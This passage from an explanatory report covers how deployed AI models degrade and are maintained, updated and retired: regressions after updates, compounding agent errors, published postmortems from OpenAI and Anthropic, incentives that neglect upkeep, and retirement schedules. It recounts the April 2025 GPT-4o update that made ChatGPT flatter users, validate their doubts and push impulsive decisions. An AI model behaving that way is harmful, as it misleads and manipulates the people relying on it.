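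The often-cited 91% figure deserves less weight than it gets. Unlike language models, the models tested were small and predicted a single number from a table. The test also compares errors from two different periods. If stock prices become more volatile, even a model trained yesterday will do badly, so an old model's higher error is weak evidence that it got worse with age.

A better way to measure how much a model has aged is to compare it with a new model tested on the same period. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of clinical prediction, does this using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. If a new model scores 0.80 on one year's patients and an old model scores 0.77 on the same patients, the new model beats guessing by 0.30 and the old one by 0.27, so the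 old model has lost 10% of that advantage.

Later medical research also finds that models decline, but not at a universal rate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes models that remained effective for more than a year before gradually declining. It also cites a study of British heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 that found strong evidence that models of surgical risk had declined. A fixed retraining schedule will therefore retrain some models unnecessarily and others too late. Vela and colleagues say that to retrain a model when it needs it, an owner must have a reliable warning signal, a safe way to retrain and a constant supply of recent correct answers, which often means paying people to label cases by hand.

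### What language models changed

The triage vendor can't retrain the developer's model on last month's patients, and it may not need to, since a general model already contains information about measles. The vendor's problem is that updates to the model can break things that used to work, which engineers call regressions.

An update can raise a model's average score and still break many answers that used to be right. Suppose an old model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 85. The new model may have fixed 13 wrong answers and broken eight right ones. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied such regressions in updates to small open-weight models. On a standard set of programming problems, each update broke between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that the old version had got right.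 They also tested whether signs such as the new model's confidence could predict which answers would break. Some signs helped on some tasks, but none worked best everywhere, so a vendor can't rely on any one sign in place of testing its own cases.

Prompts make this worse, because a prompt that works may depend on how one model version behaves. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on many combinations of a prompt and a requirement. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases after an update. Large falls were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that a reader could skim. If a vendor's nurses liked short, clear explanations, the vendor would have lost that feature without knowing that it had depended on the old model's style.

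Returning to the old version can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right, while Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 had got right. Part of that difference is expected, since going back also gives up the newer model's improvements. Losses shrank with later updates in one model family, so regressions this large may not persist.

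A model's behaviour may also change while its version number stays the same. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The paper presents this as a sign of an unannounced change in the developer's infrastructure. That is possible, but language models often give different answers to the same request, and one repeat can't show which explanation is right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that regressions after an unannounced update go undetected until users complain.

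### Faults that build up over many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, such as searching files, editing them and running programs. If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If an update lowers the per-step rate to 98%, a test of single steps will show a drop of one percentage point, but success on the 100-step task will fall to 13%.

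Real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, but *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models and still found that reliability fell geometrically with length, as in the formula. It fell most steeply in tasks where each edit built on the last, because one early mistake spoiled everything after it.

Agents that keep notes from one session to the next can get worse even if their weights never change. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces this to the stored memory, which loses detail as the agent compresses it and may mix old facts with new ones. The replies can remain well formed throughout, so the failure can go unnoticed. An agent can also reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, as Naveed and colleagues point out, so somebody has to review the whole sequence of steps and not only the final answer.

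### ChatGPT's flattering update

Developers have the weights, the logs and large engineering teams, but their own accounts of failures show that they still miss faults. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to a combination of changes. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding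 sycophancy in check. This is a clear example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues had described ten years earlier.

The new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions. After the release, VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints, including that ChatGPT was supporting users' delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem from its own monitoring and users' feedback. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

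The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could end it that quickly because it had a good earlier version to restore. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's failure a few months later took much longer to diagnose. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces it to three faults in the systems that ran the models, rather than in the models' weights. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of chip made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. At about the same time, new code exposed a bug in the software that prepares models to run on those chips, and the bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from Claude's options.

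That last bug surfaced after Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related fault. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but they didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug.

The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, few enough that a test could miss it. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of test questions right, but only 70% when requests are misrouted. The error would then lower the average score by 0.16 points, whereas chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about one point. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. In the same hypothetical test, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which is enough to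 notice if the test runs on the servers that customers use.

Users noticed the decline first, but their reports were confusing. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. On its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

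Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests and a plan to run them continuously on its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, which are more basic automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code.

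### The same pattern in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, gives a similar account of problems with its coding tool. Again, three causes overlapped, and neither internal use nor testing reproduced the problems at first. One cause was that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Another was a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, which instead cleared it at every turn, so Claude lost its record of why it was doing things. That bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests.

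The remaining cause was a patch that damaged something else. The new Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to its prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100. Weeks of testing showed no harm. After complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt, so even a one-sentence edit takes a lot of work.

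The table gives the time from the start of each fault to its repair, by the companies' own dates.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (18 September on the last platform) | 30 (44) |
| Stray characters in Claude's replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
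| Probable words dropped | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 10 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Most of the delay went into recognising a fault and finding its cause, since several repairs only reversed a recent change. In the 34-day case, however, Anthropic knew what it had changed and at first defended it. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered complaints by saying users had found the earlier setting too costly. Customers also waited for an explanation, and Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, noted in LeadDev that the full account appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

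These accounts come from two companies willing to publish their faults, and they cover only the faults that somebody noticed. Users could see ChatGPT's flattery and the Thai characters in an English reply from Claude. A nurse has no such clue when an urgency level is wrong, and the triage vendor has far fewer users to report the error.

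## Why do organisations reward launches more than upkeep?

Someone at the vendor has to look for wrong urgency levels to find them, and the vendor could use her time for something else. Participants in NIST's workshops described weak incentives for monitoring, but a company may neglect upkeep even when doing so costs it money. The causes include how it measures work, how it reacts to falling behind, whom it promotes and what its rivals are doing.

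### Paying for what can be counted

A manager at the triage vendor can easily count the features an engineer finishes, but upkeep is harder to count because a careful case review may find nothing and a prevented mistake leaves no record. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out what an employer should do when two tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only one.

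Let t₁ be the engineer's weekly hours on features and t₂ her weekly hours on upkeep. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of her effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on her total hours, so an hour of either task is equally tiring. The vendor pays her a salary, plus a₁ for each hour's worth of features and a₂ for each hour's worth of upkeep. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

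If the vendor pays an employee a higher rate for features than for upkeep, she gains by moving all her upkeep hours to features. She will do both tasks only if the two rates are equal. Since the vendor can't measure upkeep, it can't tie her pay to it, so if it wants both tasks done, it can't tie her pay to features either.

This advice depends on people working without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they will, up to some limit, and that they will divide their time as their employer asks. Suppose the engineer is content to work 40 hours a week on a plain salary, and her manager asks for 30 hours of features and 10 of upkeep. An hour of features is worth $100 to the vendor. Suppose also that each hour past 40 is harder than the last, until at 50 hours she would want $100 to work another. If the vendor pays her a $100 bonus for each hour of features, she works 50 hours, all on features.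 They are worth $5,000, less about $500 for her extra effort, which leaves $4,500. On a plain salary, the features are worth $3,000, so the salary is the better arrangement if the ten hours of upkeep are worth more than $1,500.

The all-or-nothing result depends on the tasks being perfect substitutes. In the general model, if the measure of features is accurate, the best bonus is the value of an hour of features minus the value of the upkeep it displaces. If an hour of features is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of upkeep worth $150 an hour, the best bonus is $100 − $75, or $25. A weak reward for the measurable task can be better than a strong one. But if the tasks help each other, as when reviewing old cases makes the engineer quicker at building features, the vendor should pay more for features than it otherwise would.

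Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from other industries, such as fast food. The owner of a franchised McDonald's or Burger King paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. They attribute the difference to who owns the restaurant's future value. A franchisee who lets the restaurant run down loses money, but a manager with a large sales bonus could let it run down at the company's expense.

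Some evidence from AI projects only partly fits this model. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health care, farming and road safety in India, the United States and four African countries. Many relied on nurses, farmers or wildlife patrollers to collect data on top of their normal jobs. In a few projects, field workers who were paid per task made up data, as the model predicts, but so did others who were paid nothing extra. One health worker in India had stopped taking care over the data because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month either way. A flat salary protects unmeasured work only if people are already willing to do it.

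The model also can't fully explain neglect in software companies, because most of them pay engineers a salary rather than a fee per feature. It applies only if something else, such as promotion, works like a bonus for launches. Companies do seem to offer little reward for upkeep. In *Carrot and Stick approaches when managing Technical Debt*, Besker, Martini and Bosch compared four strategies for keeping technical debt down and found that encouragement was the only one the software industry used to any extent. Research on this is recent, and according to *The use of incentives to promote technical debt management* (2022), nobody had previously studied empirically how software managers push their teams to limit debt.

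### The capability trap

A team can also stop doing upkeep because it has fallen behind. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this the capability trap, an idea based on more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors. A team's output is the hours it spends producing multiplied by its capability, which is how much it produces per hour. Upkeep maintains capability. If the team skips upkeep, it has more time to produce, and for a while its capability hardly changes.

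Suppose each member of the vendor's team spends 30 hours a week producing 30 units of output and 10 hours on upkeep, just enough to keep capability steady. Under pressure to finish a new version, they stop upkeep and produce for all 40 hours. Capability then falls by 5% a month, because old faults interrupt the work and undocumented shortcuts slow it down.

| Months without upkeep | Output per hour (1 at the start) | Weekly output |
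|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 34.3 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 29.4 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 21.6 |

Output rises by a third at once. It falls back to 30 after about 5.6 months, when 0.95ⁿ = 0.75, and keeps falling. But the early surplus keeps the team's total output since the change ahead of the old plan for nearly a year, so a manager who moves to a better job after ten months leaves with a good record.

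Getting out of the trap lowers output at first. If the team goes back to 10 hours of upkeep after six months, its output immediately drops from 29 units to 22. Those 10 hours only stop the decline, and rebuilding capability takes more. A manager who is already behind schedule will find this very hard to accept.

The trap depends on how fast capability decays. If capability decayed by 1% a month instead of 5%, output would stay above 30 for more than two years. If the vendor expected to replace the whole product within that time, it would be right to stop upkeep.

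Repenning and Sterman argue that managers don't notice what is happening because they misread the early gain. In one of their examples, a manager demands six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by cutting breaks and four by skipping improvement work and training, which the manager doesn't see. He concludes that they had been slacking and that pressure works, so he applies more the next time output falls. Workers contribute to the mistake by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else would have to admit a delay first.

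The best numbers come from the chemical company Du Pont, which found in 1991 that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, while its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team at the company built a simulation game in which employees ran a plant and saw that planned maintenance raises costs before it lowers them. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that hadn't.

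These plants didn't adopt the programme at random, so those with better managers may have joined first. A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game from 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as the theory predicts, and its pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. But BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, and the fear of losing their jobs may have motivated the staff as much as the game did. A smaller case from the refinery is stronger evidence. One team stopped the plant from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and cost $5,000, and members of the team had known how to do it for eight years.

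The trap can affect documentation as well as machinery. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) draws on Repenning's interviews with 56 people about two improvement programmes in one division of an American carmaker. The first programme cut the time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The second was meant to speed up product design, partly through a library of documented designs that engineers could reuse. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* reports that the company rated the second programme only 20% successful on the library and other changes to working habits. An engineer who skipped the documentation finished her own project sooner, but engineers on later projects then had nothing to reuse. The researchers deliberately chose one great success and one failure and built their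 theory from the same cases it explains, so the interviews show how the trap works but not how common it is.

Software offers a more independent test. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared, but automated warnings about the code were up by 30% and its complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high.

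That resembles the capability trap, but complexity rose too little to explain it fully. By the researchers' estimates, complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain in speed. They think many developers also got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Most of the projects adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, when coding tools were much weaker than they are now. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that the early gains in speed are reliable, while the effects on quality depend on the setting, the measure and how long researchers wait.

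A newer experiment traces the decay to unrepaired faults. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave AI coding agents sequences of three maintenance tasks from real projects. The agents did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier changes. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes. In two-thirds of those cases, the starting code already failed tests from earlier tasks, and the agents almost never got such code to pass every test again. When the starting code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. So fast work doesn't have to reduce capability if someone repairs the faults before the next task begins. Nobody in the experiment chose to put off a repair, so it can't explain why managers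 do.

### Prestige and promotion

In the capability trap, people neglect upkeep because they are short of time. They may also avoid it because it does little for their careers. Some of the 53 people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said that building models led to publications, jobs and residencies at AI companies, while improvements to data were hard to track and went unrewarded. Of all the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data caused a chain of later ones.

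Much of this data work happens before launch, so not all of it is upkeep. But the most common kind of cascade, which affected 55% of interviewees, arose when systems interacted with the physical world, and many of these cascades began after launch. Wind moved traffic cameras, dust settled on lenses and clinics failed to service their equipment. Such faults could take two or three years to show up, and by then the person who decided not to check the cameras may well have a different job.

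Academic prestige follows a similar pattern. Sambasivan and colleagues observe that the main AI conferences celebrated new models and left work on datasets to benchmark publications and side tracks. Naveed and colleagues found few live tests in their review of monitoring research, which gives some further support. A researcher can publish a new drift detector after a few months of work on stored data, but finding out whether it helps a hospital takes longer and the result may be disappointing.

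Engineers often say that companies promote people for launches, but the public evidence is mostly testimony. *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, an opinion piece on the blog of the software company Warp, argues that launching something new is one of the best ways to get promoted at Google, and that existing products languish as a result. Warp is not a neutral observer of Google, and the piece doesn't compare promotion rates between engineers who launch products and those who maintain them. Any large employer could make that comparison from its own records.

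In their interviews, Repenning and Sterman found that companies promoted people who rescued troubled projects, and one project leader said he had reached his own position this way. Someone who had prevented the trouble would have had no visible achievement to point to. As those who rescue projects rise, they tend to promote people like themselves. In an AI company, an engineer who works all weekend to roll back a bad update might therefore get more credit than one whose test stops a bad update before release.

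Like people who maintain AI systems, AI ethics staff ask for work that delays a release. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), employees of technology companies said product managers resisted ethics recommendations that were likely to push back a launch. The product managers were responsible for the schedule, so the ethics staff had to negotiate with them for time. Some tried to win them over by presenting ethics as a matter of product quality, and others by making their tools as easy to use as possible. A monitoring engineer without a product of her own would probably be in much the same position.

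Someone usually does some of the upkeep anyway. In the projects Sambasivan and colleagues studied, part of it fell to badly paid field workers. In open-source software, it falls to the most experienced people. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu and Poonacha K. (2025) found that less experienced contributors produced more code after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. That code needed more rework to meet the projects' standards. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code. An employer who judged them by the code they wrote would think them less productive, even though the project depended more on their reviews.

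### Competition between developers

A release can bring an AI developer new subscribers, impress investors and move it up public rankings, which mostly score models on tests. Upkeep mainly prevents losses. Even a developer that understands this may neglect upkeep because it expects its rivals to neglect it too.

Two hypothetical developers of similar size can each keep their maintenance engineers on their current model, or move them to the next model and release it a month sooner. If only one moves its engineers, it takes $30 million of revenue from the other. If both do, neither gains customers from the other. Either way, neglecting the current model costs a developer $20 million in cancelled subscriptions. The table gives one developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars.

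| | Rival maintains its model | Rival moves its engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer maintains its model | 0 | −30 |
| Developer moves its engineers | +10 | −20 |

The developer is $10 million better off if it moves its engineers off maintenance, whatever the rival does. Both therefore move them, and each loses $20 million it would have kept if both had maintained their models. Neither company can fix this by valuing upkeep more highly internally, because its managers have already counted the cost of neglect correctly.

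Evidence that this happens among leading AI developers is weaker than that for the capability trap. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees said that competition, thin margins and the race to get to market led them to rush, and sometimes to raise a model's accuracy artificially to deploy it sooner. But more than half of them worked at startups, and the interviews took place in 2020. In *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021), which draws on surveys of software practitioners, time pressure or a deadline was the most frequently cited cause of debt. But a deadline may just as well come from a client or an impatient manager as from a rival's release. Pratt and Tanjaya describe the same worry as a "race to the bottom" but don't measure it.

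Less competition might not help either. A developer without rivals could neglect its model and still keep its subscribers.

### When buyers punish bad upkeep

Reputation also gives developers a reason to maintain their models, but whether it is enough depends largely on what buyers can see. In the example, neglect costs each developer $20 million. If it cost more than $30 million, both would maintain their models, even with the same rivalry. Suppose a developer that neglected its model would lose $50 million in subscriptions if every customer noticed the decline. The $20 million loss then means that 40% notice, and upkeep becomes the better choice once more than 60% do.

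Users sometimes notice when an AI system gets worse. After users complained, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter them, and Anthropic restored Claude Code's default reasoning level. Programmers are unusually good judges of an AI tool because they use it every day and can run the code it writes. Many can also switch to a competitor's tool within an afternoon.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward the builder for finishing on time, but contracts for home renovations rarely do, although delays can be miserable for homeowners. They argue that this is because commercial work is more standardised, so its buyers can specify the quality they want and check that they got it. A homeowner who paid for speed might get a quick job with hidden defects. Similarly, customers who can check only a model's speed or price will push its developer to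 improve those, which may make the model less reliable.

The hospital is more like the homeowner. Suppose it tries the assistant alongside a rival product, and one rates 5% of patients too low and the other 7%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need to check about 2,200 cases from each. If its doctors reread 100 cases from each product every month, that would take 22 months, and both products might have new models by then. Twenty hospitals reviewing at the same rate could pool their results and finish in about five weeks.

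Buyers often judge a system before they have evidence of how it performs over time. Some practitioners interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues said that clients expected "magic" from AI and cared little about data quality, and some responded by tuning their models to do well in demonstrations. A vendor that can win a sale with a demonstration has little reason to care how the system performs in its second year, unless the client can leave cheaply.

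Customers can also reward a fault, as when their ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. People may rate an answer highly when they read it, then regret following it a month later.

Inside companies, too, concern for reputation seems to lead people to maintain mainly what outsiders can see. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics professionals, found that the successful measures were narrow and either appealed to regulators or customers or seemed immediately necessary to avoid a public-relations crisis. By that pattern, a company would quickly repair a chatbot that insults people but might not fix a slow decline in triage accuracy.

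Even when buyers punish bad upkeep, they may do so too late to help. Repenning and Sterman describe how chemical plants with frequent breakdowns became known for late deliveries and lost business, which left them with less money for maintenance. Losing customers can make it harder for a company already in the capability trap to get out. The triage vendor's reputation also depends on what the hospital knows, but the assistant's mistakes hurt patients, who didn't choose it and can't cancel the subscription.

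## Who pays when a model is changed or retired?

The developer can withdraw the model behind the triage assistant, though patients can't cancel the assistant itself. Retirement frees the developer's machines and staff but leaves its customers with most of the resulting work. Unlike many consequences of poor upkeep, this work is easy to trace to a decision, because the developer announces a retirement date and everyone who uses the model has to act before then.

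### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish their plans for retiring models, as does Microsoft, which hosts its own and other companies' models on a service called Foundry. Their promises differ, especially for previews, which are early versions offered for trial.

| Company | Shortest notice it promises | What happens on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
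| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | No fixed period in its release notes | Requests often go to a newer model |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews | Requests go to a newer model or fail, often depending on a setting |

Anthropic gives customers more warning than 60 days' notice alone. For each active model, it also publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire the model, usually a year after release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that date was 29 September 2026. Anthropic announced the retirement on 30 September and switched the model off 61 days later, on 30 November.

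Microsoft goes further and sets the retirement date of a generally available model at launch, normally 18 months ahead. But customers learn which model will replace it only 90 to 120 days before that date, because a model Microsoft chose earlier might no longer be the best one available.

Pinning a version protects a customer only until the retirement date. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether switching from the dated name of GPT-5 mini to the undated one was a safe way to migrate. It isn't, because both names will stop working on 11 December 2026.

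In Google's Gemini API, even a model name with a version number may not always refer to the same model. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that such rerouting is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error while a rerouted request returns a normal-looking answer from a different model. That is right for the triage assistant, where rerouting could cause a failure that nobody notices. But a shop that uses a model to write product descriptions might prefer a slightly different description to none. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose between an automatic upgrade and a shutdown, which seems better than imposing either on everyone.

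### How long models last

For Claude and GPT models, the table counts from the date in the version's name, which may differ from the release date by a few days. The release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page on an independent tracking site.

| Model | First date | Notice | Shutdown or rerouting | Days of notice | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 189 | 22 |
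| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 62 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 29 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 26 Feb 2026 | 9 Mar 2026 | 11 | 4 |
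| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 0 | 2 |

Anthropic gave about six months' notice for several models in the first half of 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. The long notices may have been the exception, since it gave 63 days for its first models in 2024. OpenAI is giving the full six months for GPT-5 but only 92 days for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, though it gives neither reason for these models in its schedule.

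Google gave its customers the least information to plan with. On 18 September 2026 it wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice. Forty-five days later it announced that, from 1 December, it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If Noora Health's emergency triage was still calling 2.5 Flash through the Gemini API, its team had 29 days to find out whether Flash-Lite picks out the same symptoms from a mother's message. Google's separate cloud service for businesses has been more predictable. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* gives fixed versions of Gemini 1.5 a retirement date exactly a year after release.

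KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counted 29 retirements on Microsoft's schedule from 7 December 2026 and found that 20 of the models had no replacement listed. Both numbers match the full table it published, but the situation is less serious than they suggest, because 12 of the 20 are previews, which Microsoft advises customers not to use in production. The other eight include two OpenAI speech models, whisper and tts-hd, and OpenAI lists successors for both on its own schedule. Still, all eight had less than seven weeks left, and under its own policy Microsoft should have named their replacements by then.

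Microsoft also tells customers that it can't extend retirement dates, but it does change them for everyone. In a June 2026 copy of the schedule, Microsoft planned to retire the oldest version of GPT-4o on 1 October. By December the date was 14 January 2027, so a customer who had rushed to meet the first deadline could have waited. The date for gpt-realtime-2, a voice model, moved up from 6 May 2027 to 20 January 2027.

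A reseller may withdraw a model even sooner. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Sonnet 5, seven months before the earliest date Anthropic expects to retire it.

### What an old model costs its developer

A hosted model occupies machines even when few people use it. Suppose one running copy needs eight chips that cost $3 an hour each. The copy costs $24 an hour however many requests it answers, so if customers leave for newer models and requests fall from 1,000 an hour to ten, the cost per request rises from 2.4 cents to $2.40. The developer also needs spare copies in case one fails, and more copies in any region where customers' data has to stay.

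Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Google gave a similar reason when it limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users in September. OpenAI instead mentions reliability and a simpler choice of models in its email to customers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*.

Each live version also adds security work. If a prompt gets past one model's safeguards, the developer has to try it on every other model in service and may need a different fix for each. Anthropic had 18 Claude models running in early December 2026. It now tests each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, so every old model that Claude Code still offers makes small changes take longer. The engineers who do this work have less time to look for faults in the models that most customers use.

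These costs rarely make it impossible to keep a model running, so a retirement date is largely a commercial decision about who will pay for the machines. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to run customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI's own shutdown.

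### What customers have to do

Switching to a replacement model takes one line of code, but dealing with changes in its output is harder. According to a summary of Microsoft's guidance by news.baeke.info (2026), the replacement may write longer and more cautious summaries or leave out fields that other software expects, while the error rate stays flat. The customer has to test for such changes and rewrite its prompts to correct them.

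Some requests fail outright. Anthropic recommends replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5.5, and Digital Matters' *Claude Sonnet 5.5 Ships With Breaking API Changes* (2026) reports that five kinds of request that worked with Sonnet 5 fail with Sonnet 5.5. Newer Claude models also reject unusual values for temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. If the triage vendor had lowered the temperature to keep urgency levels consistent, it would now have to do that through its prompt.

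The hospital's safety committee also has to act. It approved the assistant based on tests of the old model and must decide whether that approval covers the new one. If the committee meets once a month and the vendor needs six weeks to test, 61 days' notice leaves time for only one meeting, with no chance to seek approval again if the first attempt fails.

Many users have a much easier time. In *Model Deprecation* (2026), Steve Jones of the software company Redgate, writing as way0utwest, compares a change of model to a technology upgrade mixed with a change of staff. But his own moves from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then to 5.5 caused him no disruption, and he notes that Sonnet 5.5 is cheaper than Sonnet 4.5. Someone who reads each answer before using it can adapt along the way, unlike software that passes urgency levels straight into a hospital's queue.

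When a model is retired, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies, as Anthropic acknowledges. No amount of testing restores that access. *What Prompts Don't Say*, for example, tested versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3's weights can repeat the tests on that model, but the GPT-4o tests will be hard for other researchers to repeat after OpenAI shuts down its dated versions of the model in January 2027.

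### When three more months are worth buying

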